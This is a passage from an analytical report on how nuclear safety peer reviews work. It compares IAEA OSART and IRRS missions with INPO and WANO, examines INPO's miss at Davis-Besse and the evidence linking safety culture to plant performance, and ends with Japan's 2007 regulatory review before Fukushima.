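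European pressure to host reviews worked on both strong and weak states. A Swedish official who had helped draft the Convention told GAO that reviews were increasingly serving as a measure of a country's safety standards. The European regulators' group ENSREG encouraged every EU member to host one, and the EU's 2009 directive then required each member to invite an international review of at least part of its regulatory system every ten years. Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden all had working reactors but had not hosted an IRRS mission by 2009. Sweden hosted its first in 2012 and another in 2022, consistent with the ten-year rule. Hosting a review is now little evidence of an EU member's willingness, although members still have some choice over timing and scope.

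The overall direction of the bias is therefore unclear. France is by far the most frequent OSART host, and it did not need to be persuaded with aid or the prospect of EU membership. But many early reviews of regulators took place in countries whose reactors worried their neighbours. A comparison that combines the two groups could make reviews look much better or much worse than they are.

### Iran, a host outside the Convention

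Iran doesn't fit neatly into either group. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* still listed it as a non-party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety in February 2026, 16 years after IAEA reviewers advised it to join. In 2010 Russian officials told GAO that Russia might make further help with Iran's nuclear programme conditional on membership. In 2011 Iran announced that it had begun the legal steps to join, but it has not completed them.

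The IAEA also still lists Iran as a non-party to a related treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste. Iran's parliament voted 138 to four in July 2019 to join it, with conditions attached, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Accession Bill to the Joint Convention on Spent Fuel* (2019). Iran Watch's *Iran Accession Bill to the Joint Convention* (2019) reports that parliament amended the bill that December. Iran has, however, belonged since 2000 to the treaties on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and on helping after one.

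Iran has nevertheless hosted several reviews. After the 2010 mission to its regulator, it hosted an OSART mission in 2018. That mission had no follow-up by May 2022. Iran's government also requested a review of two research reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Their operator told the IAEA that it would request a follow-up in 2027. So Iran accepts visits that it can arrange one at a time but avoids a standing duty to report and answer questions.

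Iran's isolation is partly political. NS Energy's *Iran Advances Its Nuclear Programme* reports that Mohammad Reza Kardan, the head of Iran's regulator, said he had very little communication with other regulators because of sanctions. In June 2025, after American and Israeli strikes, the body that vets Iranian legislation approved a bill to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to AFP's *Iran vetting body okays bill suspending cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* (2025). Further missions may be difficult to arrange while relations are this bad.

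The IAEA also had poor contact with the Bushehr nuclear plant after a strike about 200 metres from its reactor in 2026. Russia's envoy in Vienna said the agency had no phone connection to the plant and learned the details from Russia (Sputnik's *Application of IAEA Nuclear Safety Rules to Iran Important Step* (2026)). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Russia built the reactor, so this account needs independent confirmation. Convention membership would probably not have helped, since members report every three years and the Convention provides no emergency line.

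### Comparisons that could reduce the bias

The simplest improvement is to compare a plant with itself before and after a review. This removes the effect of lasting differences between hosts and non-hosts, such as a better design or a richer owner. But plants also change for other reasons, including regression to the mean after a bad year.

Plants that host a review later can serve as a comparison for those that host one earlier. Suppose that plants reviewed in 2015 cut their unplanned outages from 300 hours a year to 240, a fall of 60. Over the same period, plants not reviewed until 2020 cut theirs from 320 hours to 290, a fall of 30. Both groups were willing to host, so the second group's improvement is a reasonable guess at how much the first would have improved without a review. The estimated effect of the review is the difference between the two falls, a reduction of 30 hours a year.

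France is probably the best place to compare plants that hosted OSART missions early with plants that hosted them later. It had hosted 34 missions by 2022, nearly one a year since 1985, and one company, EDF, runs all its reactors under one regulator. The comparison would still be misleading if EDF sent reviewers first to the plants that worried it most. Researchers could check this by testing whether early and late hosts were improving at the same rate before any of them had a mission.

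Researchers would also need to start counting from the request for a review rather than the visit, because a plant may begin to improve as soon as it knows that reviewers are coming. Plants awaiting a review may also pick up ideas early, because the IAEA lets up to three observers from future hosts join a team. This early learning would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

The European ten-year rule allows another comparison, because its deadline brought in some states that might not have volunteered. Researchers could check whether regulators in those states changed more than similar regulators outside the EU. But EU members had to write the directive into national law within months of the Fukushima accident, which led governments everywhere to re-examine their plants. It would be hard to separate the effects of the rule from those of the accident.

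Comparing early hosts with later ones also measures the effect only on states that agree to host. In the example above, willing states would leave 10 per cent of their faults unfixed without a review, while unwilling ones would leave 60 per cent. Reviews might do far more good in the unwilling states, but a study of willing ones couldn't show it.

The IAEA could get stronger evidence by drawing lots to decide which plants go first when several governments request missions for the same period. Every plant would still get its review. The main obstacle is that the agency has carried out fewer than five OSART missions a year since 2009, so even after a decade the experiment would include fewer than fifty. That might be enough to detect a large change in outages or worker dose, but not a change in the risk of a severe accident.

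## Industry peer review compared with IAEA review

The IAEA carries out fewer than five OSART missions a year, and only at a government's request. INPO, the American industry's own review body, carried out nearly 1,200 plant evaluations in its first 30 years, or about 40 a year in a single country. The average American plant had more than 16, according to 2010 testimony by James Ellis, then INPO's president, reprinted in Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011). Plants that had hosted any OSART missions by 2022 had hosted fewer than two on average. INPO also has a stronger reputation for changing how plants run.

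### How INPO evaluates a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry, and its report describes how INPO reviewed plants at that time. INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers from other companies who joined for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing the report and going through it with INPO's president. At the site they watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, engineering, training and the plant's record of correcting its own faults. The plant then had to explain in writing how it would deal with each problem.

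INPO also graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent received a 1, 40 to 50 per cent received a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent, or seven to ten sites, received a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

Each year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear companies in a private room and showed them the grade of every site. If a site had a 4, its company's chief executive had to explain why at the meeting. At the conference dinner, before a larger audience, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

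The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. American plants insure against on-site damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company within the industry. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies, and NEIL charged the best-graded sites less. The oil spill commission calls this a "tremendous financial incentive" but gives no figures for the discounts. Losing insurance altogether was probably the bigger threat. NEIL required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and by 2010 no company had tried to leave. Ellis testified that plants had to insure through NEIL, so INPO membership was only formally voluntary.

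INPO was also backed by a powerful regulator, the NRC. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, put the NRC's staff at about 4,000 and its budget at $1 billion a year, roughly ten times INPO's. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about any plant with serious problems. According to Stoneturn Consultants, NRC staff also read INPO's plant assessments to check that they had not missed anything.

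### How INPO gained its influence

INPO started out much weaker. In its first years it gave no grades and sent every evaluation report to the whole industry. Chief executives worried about what their peers would read, so the reports were worded too tactfully to have much force. Ellis testified that some companies didn't respond to the findings. In 1985 a group of senior executives under Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, recommended changes. INPO toughened its language, introduced the grades and began sending each report only to the company concerned. Inspectors could now be blunt in private, and the grades kept up the pressure from other companies.

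People in the industry often cite the Peach Bottom plant as proof of INPO's power. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. A year later they found little improvement. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant, and met privately with him and his colleagues, but the next evaluation still found many problems. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

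Taylor and Wolak describe this as a stalemate that INPO's panel broke. By leaving out the shutdown, they make peer pressure look stronger than it was. Letters, visits and private meetings hadn't swayed the company's leaders, who left only after a federal order had closed their plant. But the oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted that order. INPO's panel also criticized senior managers, whom the NRC was less used to judging. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry had resisted federal inspection of management, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO's programmes instead.

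### How WANO and OSART differ

WANO uses similar methods, but its members answer to regulators in about 30 countries and run reactors of very different designs. In a 2012 review of reactor accidents, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences concluded that WANO's "lack of real authority" had limited it mainly to sharing information. The Academy also found no effective financial incentive for operators to follow WANO's advice.

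| | INPO (about 2010) | WANO (since Fukushima) | OSART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | INPO staff, industry employees on long loan, and peers from other companies | A team from outside the host company | IAEA staff and outside specialists |
| Frequency | Every two years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two | When the state requests a mission |
| Compulsion | Members must take part, and the insurer expects membership | Members must take part | None |
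| Rating | 1 to 5, shown to the chief executives of all US nuclear companies | A number, given to the plant's chief executive | No overall rating |
| Publicity | Confidential, but the insurer and regulator have access | Confidential | Report released after 90 days unless the state objects |
| Consequence of a bad result | Explanation to peers, higher premiums, a warning to the regulator | Disapproval from peers | A follow-up visit, if the state invites one |

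OSART is the most open of the three, so publicity probably doesn't explain INPO's stronger reputation. The clearest difference is what a company loses if it does badly in a review.

### Rees's case for INPO

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of why American companies accepted all this. The title echoes a remark by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident could have ended nuclear power in the United States, so every company had a stake in how its worst-run rival behaved. Utilities had already cancelled nearly 100 planned or half-built reactors after Three Mile Island.

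Officials told Rees that before that accident each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". Afterwards the companies developed common standards and pressed the weakest performers to meet them. One chief executive he quotes called the annual ranking "management by embarrassment" and said that nobody wanted to look like a poor performer in front of his peers. Rees found that INPO's board, though made up of industry executives, rarely overruled its staff. When American plants improved, INPO raised its standards. In the mid-1980s it compared American plants with those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland and found that the American plants were behind.

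Rees depended partly on the industry for access, which is one objection to his book. He relied on executives to describe the closed meetings, and they had reason to present self-regulation as a success. INPO also fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years, until 1993, to keep its assessments private. But Stoneturn Consultants report that Rees got INPO's papers from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a reactor owner that has to release documents on request because it is also a federal agency.

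Three later studies are favourable to INPO, but they add less independent support than they seem to because they all draw on Rees's book. Stoneturn Consultants couldn't get a meeting with INPO in the two months they had, so they relied mainly on Rees and on Ellis's testimony. Taylor and Wolak use the same two sources for much of their account, and the oil spill commission cites Rees extensively. All three could therefore have repeated a mistake in Rees's book.

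The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Rees includes an appendix of safety indicators, and American plants did improve in those years. But every nuclear company had joined INPO, and the NRC was meanwhile tightening its own rules. Some states also began to reward owners for reliable plants. From 1988, for example, California's regulator fixed a price for power from the Diablo Canyon plant that was far above its running costs, so its owner lost money whenever a reactor was off. Rees's evidence makes it plausible that INPO changed how executives behaved, and helps trace how in the Peach Bottom case, but we can't use it to determine how much of the national improvement INPO caused.

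Secrecy makes the claim harder to check. Sillin's group wanted INPO to name both the best plants and those that needed special attention, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, also called for the industry to identify chronic poor performers publicly. Stoneturn Consultants agreed with that aim but thought the owners should publish the findings themselves. INPO argues that people speak more freely in private, and the tactful early reports support this. But those reports show only that inspectors softened detailed criticism when other companies could read it, not that publishing a grade would have the same effect.

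The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. It has also accused INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away the metal. No accident followed. The lid is part of one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world, and NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* calls the damage a near-failure of that barrier. GAO called it the most serious safety issue for American nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

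The warning signs had been visible for years. The owner's *Root Cause Analysis Report* describes white, powdery acid deposits on the lid during the 1996 refuelling outage. By 1998 some of the deposits were rust-coloured. In 2000 they were hard and red, and they blocked several of the holes staff used to inspect the lid. Workers tried to wash them off, but the job took 282 working hours instead of the planned 30, and the engineer in charge ran out of time. The plant restarted with acid still on the lid and no written assessment of whether that was safe. Other plants of the same make had begun cutting larger inspection openings in the early 1990s. A contractor had offered several times to do this at Davis-Besse, but the owner hadn't gone ahead.

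On its two-year cycle, INPO would have evaluated Davis-Besse about three times between the 1996 outage and the discovery. None of those visits led the owner to find the leak. The plant can't have received a 5, since INPO gave none between the late 1980s and 2010. This is a serious failure, because INPO's teams examined, among other things, how a plant handled known faults. Meanwhile, the industry's overall scores were improving. Taylor and Wolak cite an average index of INPO's performance measures that almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

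The regulator, the NRC, also missed the problem. It had resident inspectors and the power to close the plant, yet it let the owner postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other reactors. INPO shares the blame, since spreading such lessons was one of its main jobs.

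INPO later told utilities in a confidential report that the cause was Davis-Besse putting production ahead of safety, and warned that other plants might be doing the same. The public learned of the warning only because someone leaked it to the New York Times (Schaefer 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). One miss in more than a thousand evaluations doesn't show that INPO is ineffective, but outsiders can't tell how often it misses a failing plant because they usually can't see its assessments.

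### WANO before and after Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to WANO, as nearly all operators do, but membership did not prevent the 2011 accident. In its first report on the causes, the Japanese government listed poorly protected backup power and tsunami defences based on folklore and the traces of past waves, according to a summary by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Visiting operators who watch a shift at work are unlikely to notice that a sea wall is too low. They are better placed to pass on warnings from other plants, which is WANO's main purpose. The Academy cites Fukushima and the French plant Le Blayais as examples of the industry's continuing failure to act on precursors.

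After the accident, WANO made its reviews more frequent and began quarterly monitoring. The monitoring now covers more than 400 reactors, but that doesn't show whether WANO challenged plants whose data were worrying, or whether their owners acted. The four-year gap between full reviews is still twice as long as INPO's was in 2010. The changes also didn't give WANO an equivalent of the insurer and single regulator that back INPO.

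### Which features seem to matter

INPO's own history provides some evidence, since it sent teams to plants both before and after the changes of the mid-1980s. Some companies ignored INPO when it relied on tactful reports. By Ellis's account, it got better results once it combined blunt private criticism with grades that other chief executives could see. The timing fits the larger fall in unplanned outages after 1986, but the fall can't be attributed to the grades alone because the NRC was also putting more pressure on plants in those years.

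A regulator with the power to close plants was probably just as important. At Peach Bottom, executives lost their jobs over INPO's criticism only after the NRC had closed the plant. The oil spill commission also describes how, in 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". But the banks also had different incentives from nuclear companies. Taylor and Wolak argue that one nuclear accident threatens every company in the industry, which gives the companies a reason to restrain each other that banks apparently lacked.

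The evidence on insurance is more limited. It explains why no company left INPO, but without figures for the discounts, we can't tell whether a better grade saved a company much money.

INPO also worked in unusually favourable conditions. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, lists a single shared crisis, nearly identical technology, few trade secrets and regional companies that hardly competed with each other. Ellis is an insider, but the list helps explain why companies were willing to lend staff and show each other their faults. Competition has since increased. Taylor and Wolak worry that very high electricity prices could tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that ought to shut down, although Hausman found no decline in safety at plants sold to independent companies.

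Those conditions are harder to reproduce across borders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that after an accident abroad, people in the industry often say they don't build or run their reactors that way. After Chernobyl, Western operators had some grounds for saying so. WANO can shorten its review cycle and rate plants, but a company that thinks a foreign accident couldn't happen at home has less reason to press a badly run plant in another country to improve.

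## Whether the idea of safety culture changed plant safety

INPO blamed the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse on an owner that put production ahead of safety. The nuclear industry calls the habit of putting safety first a *safety culture*. The term comes from an IAEA report, so its history is a useful test of what a nonbinding mechanism can achieve. The idea clearly spread around the world, but it is harder to show that it changed what organizations do, and harder still to show that it made plants safer.

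### From the Chernobyl report to national rules

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. It wrote that formal procedures were not enough without a "nuclear safety culture". It used the term again in 1988 but gave little guidance on how to assess it. INSAG first defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes plant safety "an overriding priority", so that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

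This definition leaves open the hardest judgement, which is recognizing that an issue is significant in the first place. Staff at Davis-Besse failed to do this. *Taming Prometheus*, by the sociologist Silbey (2009), points out that Perin, who studied four nuclear plants, called this recognition the crux of the problem.

INSAG expected every organization to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it added a list of questions for each to ask itself. INSAG also said that governments should pass laws and give regulators enough staff, money and power. Managers should define responsibilities, train people and audit their work, and staff should work carefully and question what they see.

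IAEA (1998) admitted that the definition of safety culture was widely known but that its practical applications were not. The agency later put the definition into its safety requirements and extended it from nuclear plants to radiation protection in general (ICRPaedia, *Safety culture*, 2019). It has since published a model that organizations can use to set goals and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

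In the United States, the NRC said in 1989 that plant managers had a duty to foster a safety culture. After an incident that was almost certainly Davis-Besse, it changed its inspections to give culture more attention. NRC staff started from INSAG's definition when drafting a full policy, and a workshop with industry and the public then agreed on new wording. The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff jointly commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals.

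The Day's *NRC issues safety culture policy* lists the policy's nine traits: leadership on safety, finding and fixing problems, personal accountability, sound work processes, continuous learning, freedom to raise concerns, good communication about safety, respect at work and a questioning attitude. The NRC can't enforce the policy, because a policy statement is not a regulation. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) complained that the NRC called a positive culture important but did nothing to require one.

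The language of culture can support very different policies. British safety authorities had their own definition of safety culture by 1993. More recently, *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, asked nuclear regulators and companies to make organizational culture a priority and to tackle excessive risk aversion and "proceduralism". The industry's reply stressed keeping pace with the sector's biggest expansion in decades. INSAG had also warned against following procedures mechanically, but it wanted people to be more alert to danger.

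### Whether organizations changed

Silbey searched newspapers, magazines, academic journals and law reviews for the term "safety culture". She found no references before 1980, 570 in the decade before 2000, and more than 2,250 articles from 2000 to 2007. Her count covers all industries, and some of the increase may come from databases adding more text. The count is good evidence that people talked about safety culture more, but not that they worked differently.

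American inspections offer some evidence that the idea of safety culture changed what the regulator does, but they don't show whether it changed what plants do. According to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), NRC inspectors who find a fault, such as maintenance done without an approved work order, can also record an underlying cause. The cause may be human performance, poor handling of known problems, or a workplace where people are afraid to raise concerns. If at least four findings in 12 months share one of the first two kinds of cause, and the NRC doubts that the plant is doing enough about it, the agency declares a "substantive cross-cutting issue".

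There is less evidence on how to improve a safety culture. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reviewed the research for the NRC and called for more attention to how organizations create and strengthen one, which suggests researchers still knew little about which interventions work.

Inspection records may become less useful for answering this question. NRC staff have recommended simplifying the cross-cutting programme. In March 2026 the commission also voted for a leaner system of oversight. Together with other changes, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors who spend less time at a plant will probably find fewer faults, so the number of findings could fall even if nothing improves.

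### The survey of American plants

Sixteen years after Chernobyl, researchers had not established that culture contributes to safety, though *Safety Culture* (Sorensen, 2002), a review for an NRC advisory committee, described a "widespread belief" that it does. Morrow and colleagues tried to establish the link with a survey of almost the whole American industry. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO, which owned the survey data.

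In the summer of 2010, the survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen workers at 63 nuclear sites, 97 per cent of those in operation. It produced 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. Workers rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers kept 60 of the original 110 statements and grouped them into nine factors, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and quality of training. They then compared each site's average score with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

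The table shows the correlations with the overall culture score. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect negative one.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 | Both years |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 | 2011 |
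| Inspection findings with a recorded underlying cause | −0.39 | −0.20 | 2010 |
| Findings blamed on human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 | 2010 |
| Findings blamed on handling of known problems | −0.37 | −0.27 | Both years |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26 | 2011 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 | 2011 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 | Both years |
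| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 | 2010 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 | 2011 |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 | Neither |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, but the pattern is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The relationships are modest. Culture and scrams shared 14 per cent of their variation in 2010 and 7 per cent in 2011, as measured by the square of their correlation.

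Morrow and colleagues say that the relationships were generally weaker and less consistent a year later. This is only partly true for the overall score, since five of the 11 correlations weakened and six strengthened. The decline is clearer when they use all nine factors together to predict performance. The factors accounted for 23 to 52 per cent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures, but for 2011 the result was significant for only two, complaints to the NRC (48 per cent) and chemical impurities (27 per cent).

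Even these percentages overstate how much the factors explain, because with 63 sites, nine factors unrelated to performance would account for about 15 per cent of the variation by chance. After a standard correction, the factors accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scrams in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2011. The correlations for individual factors could also change from year to year. Sites where staff rated their training highly had noticeably fewer scrams in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but the relationship had almost vanished a year later (−0.09).

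Some of the performance measures are also close to what the survey measured. Inspectors use their own judgement when they blame a fault on human performance, and the complaints came from the same workforces that answered the survey. Scrams and lost output are better tests because they depend less on anyone's opinion.

The survey also gives reason to doubt how much people at the same plant share a culture. Average scores differed significantly between sites, but the published statistics imply that only about 6 per cent of the variation in individual scores was between sites, and the rest was among people at the same site.

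The correlations are similar to those in other industries. Three reviews that pooled earlier studies found correlations between culture and accidents or injuries of 0.22 to 0.39 in absolute value. Studies that follow organizations over time give less clear results. In one five-year study, a better safety climate led to safer behaviour, which led to fewer accidents the next year, but climate did not predict accidents directly.

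Newer nuclear research adds little so far. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) state that safety performance improves with culture, but they cite Morrow and colleagues and two of the same reviews, so their statement isn't independent support. *Interpretive Guide* (King and Hammond, 2023) explains a study of culture and safety indicators at American nuclear waste clean-up operations, but that study can't show whether culture prevents scrams. All these nuclear studies come from the United States, so they also can't show whether the idea did more good in countries with weaker regulators.

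### Whether culture was the cause

In the 2010 results, plant performance could easily have affected the survey answers, rather than the other way around. The survey took place between June and August, but the performance figures cover the whole year, so many of the scrams (emergency shutdowns) had already happened. Staff at a plant with three scrams that spring might well have had a low opinion of its management by July.

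The 2011 figures largely avoid this timing problem, but Nichols and colleagues found that badly run plants often stay badly run, and Morrow and colleagues did not adjust for past performance. Lost output had almost no relationship with culture in 2010 but a clear one in 2011. If poor performance had damaged morale, we would expect the 2010 relationship to be at least as strong. However, with only 63 sites, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

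Morrow and colleagues accept that a single survey can't establish cause, and they call for repeated surveys over several years. Those surveys would still have to separate the effects of culture from those of everything else good managers do. The industry's account, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, attributes two decades of improvement to culture, the NRC, INPO and rules based on risk, without separating their effects.

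Staff also have reasons to answer surveys favourably. The average score was 5.61 out of 7, and the researchers had asked senior managers to encourage people to take part. If staff everywhere exaggerated by the same amount, the correlations would not change, but if staff at the worst plants were the most afraid to be honest, those plants would look better than they were and the relationship with performance would probably seem weaker. The bias is therefore a bigger problem for judging a single plant by its score than for the correlations. Morrow and colleagues note that no one has established what score counts as healthy.

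Another objection is that investigators often diagnose a bad culture only after an accident. After Fukushima, for example, they criticized a belief that Japanese plants could not fail. Silbey gives the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, although fatigue was also common at its refineries that had not had a major accident. The American survey avoids this hindsight because it scored every site in the same way and included later performance. But it compared the scores with scrams and complaints, not severe accidents.

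Measures that prevent minor accidents may not prevent disasters. BP's injury rates had been improving before the explosion, which made the company wrongly confident that it was also controlling the risks of its industrial processes. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) discusses the work of Hopkins, who argues that routine safety procedures don't make the worst accidents less likely. He recommends looking for specific warning events. In his example from air traffic control, aircraft must stay two miles apart, and controllers must fully investigate if two come within a mile and a half of each other. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they screen incident reports for precursors. A good culture may encourage people to report such events, but someone still has to act on the reports.

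### Who gets the blame

Silbey's objection is more fundamental. She identifies three ideas of culture in the research. Some writers treat culture as attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour. Others treat it as something managers can engineer through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. She prefers the third, in which culture emerges from daily work and from conflicts between groups with unequal power, so managers can't simply install it.

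She supports this with Sagan's research on American nuclear weapons. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off. The military kept such bombers flying as a backup to its missiles and submarines. Sagan also found that rivalry and secrecy within the military kept people from learning from near misses. These cases show that backup systems can cause accidents and that organizations can fail to learn, but they don't show that training or reporting never helps. Silbey's point about conflict is stronger, and the wide differences of opinion within each American plant are consistent with it.

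Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) also object to separating "safety culture" from the rest of an organization's culture. For example, workers may keep quiet about a fault because they fear losing their jobs, whatever they think about safety.

Silbey worries most that talk of culture shifts responsibility from owners and regulators to the workers with the least power. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, an American industry spokesman pointed to differences in "safety culture" between countries. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Her example of a fatal 1988 train crash in London is less convincing. She says the judge who investigated it focused on workers when he called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime, but managers would have to make all of those changes.

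INSAG wrote its 1991 report mainly for senior managers and gave governments duties too, which is a fair reply to Silbey. But it also traces almost every problem at a plant to human error and calls its section on individuals "especially important", so an owner could use it to support either view. Reason (1997) offers a better defence in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, arguing that shared practices are the main influence on an organization's culture and that managers and regulators can change the conditions in which people work. Miller and colleagues likewise recommend reforms aimed at managers' behaviour and decisions.

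The American survey also gives little support for blaming workers. Management's commitment to safety was related to many of the performance measures, while workers' sense of personal responsibility was related to few. One reason is that nearly everyone said they felt responsible (the average was 6.54 out of 7), which left little variation to compare with plant performance.

Silbey adds that talk of safety culture spread as governments weakened regulation, though she doesn't claim that one caused the other. American nuclear power didn't fit this pattern in the late 1980s, when the NRC first told managers to foster a safety culture, because it was also keeping unsafe plants shut. It may fit better now that the NRC is cutting inspections, although the agency justifies the cuts mainly by plants' improved performance. Relying on a good culture to make up for fewer inspections would be risky, because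 every site in the survey was under NRC oversight, so the survey can't show how well a good culture works without it.

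## Japan before and after Fukushima Daiichi

Japan hosted IAEA reviews of its nuclear regulator before and after the March 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The first, in June 2007, examined the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which oversaw the country's reactors until after the accident. Teams came in 2016, 2020 and 2026 to examine its successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Reviewers gave much the same advice in 2007 and 2016 on one important point, the powers of inspectors, so we can compare how Japan responded each time.

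### What the 2007 mission found

The first mission lasted six days and covered only nuclear power plants. Ten regulators from nine countries took part, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). They spent most of the first three days discussing presentations by Japanese officials. On the fourth day, four of them visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and its inspectors while colleagues held interviews in Tokyo. The team delivered a draft report at midday on the fifth day, which praised Japan's "comprehensive national legal and governmental framework". The final version contained ten recommendations, 18 suggestions and 17 good practices.

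The team assessed NISA's independence too generously. NISA was part of the economy ministry and attached to its energy agency, both of which promoted nuclear power. IAEA standards require a regulator to be "effectively independent" of such bodies. The reviewers decided that NISA was, and suggested only that the law could reflect this more clearly. Yet their own report contained reasons to doubt it. The minister responsible for promoting nuclear power also signed reactor licences, and NISA's career officials could rotate through other departments of the ministry. The reviewers treated this rotation as a temporary loss of expertise and did not discuss whether it might affect an official's judgement.

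They were more worried that NISA was overbearing, because it seemed to "direct and overrule" companies instead of listening to them. They encouraged NISA to build mutual trust with the companies. After the accident, investigators blamed collusion between regulators and the industry. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a regulator can dictate small details while letting companies decide how large a tsunami to prepare for.

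The team was more critical of the inspection system. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law limited when they could carry out inspections, interview staff and request certain information. Outside those periods, they sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that NISA ensure inspections could take place at any time. The team also wanted a clearer legal basis for closing a plant that was badly run but had no faulty equipment.

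Japan had no legal requirements for accidents more severe than a plant's design allowed for, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily, at NISA's strong request. The reviewers only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. Their list of five priorities included a staffing plan and NISA's internal management system, but not this suggestion or inspectors' powers.

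Two other recommendations look more important in hindsight. NISA shared responsibility for safety guides with the Nuclear Safety Commission, a supervisory and advisory body in the Cabinet Office, and the team asked for a clearer division of their roles. The team also found that Japan had usually taken no action after events at foreign plants. For example, companies acted promptly on pipe breaks and clogged cooling-system filters only after experience in Japan showed the same risk. The team recommended that NISA use inspection and enforcement to make companies learn from foreign plants.

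### How the tsunami disabled the plant

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast, and the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. But their fuel still gave off heat, and most of the cooling systems needed electricity. The earthquake had cut all six power lines to the site, so emergency diesel generators took over (Acton and Hibbs, *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, 2012).

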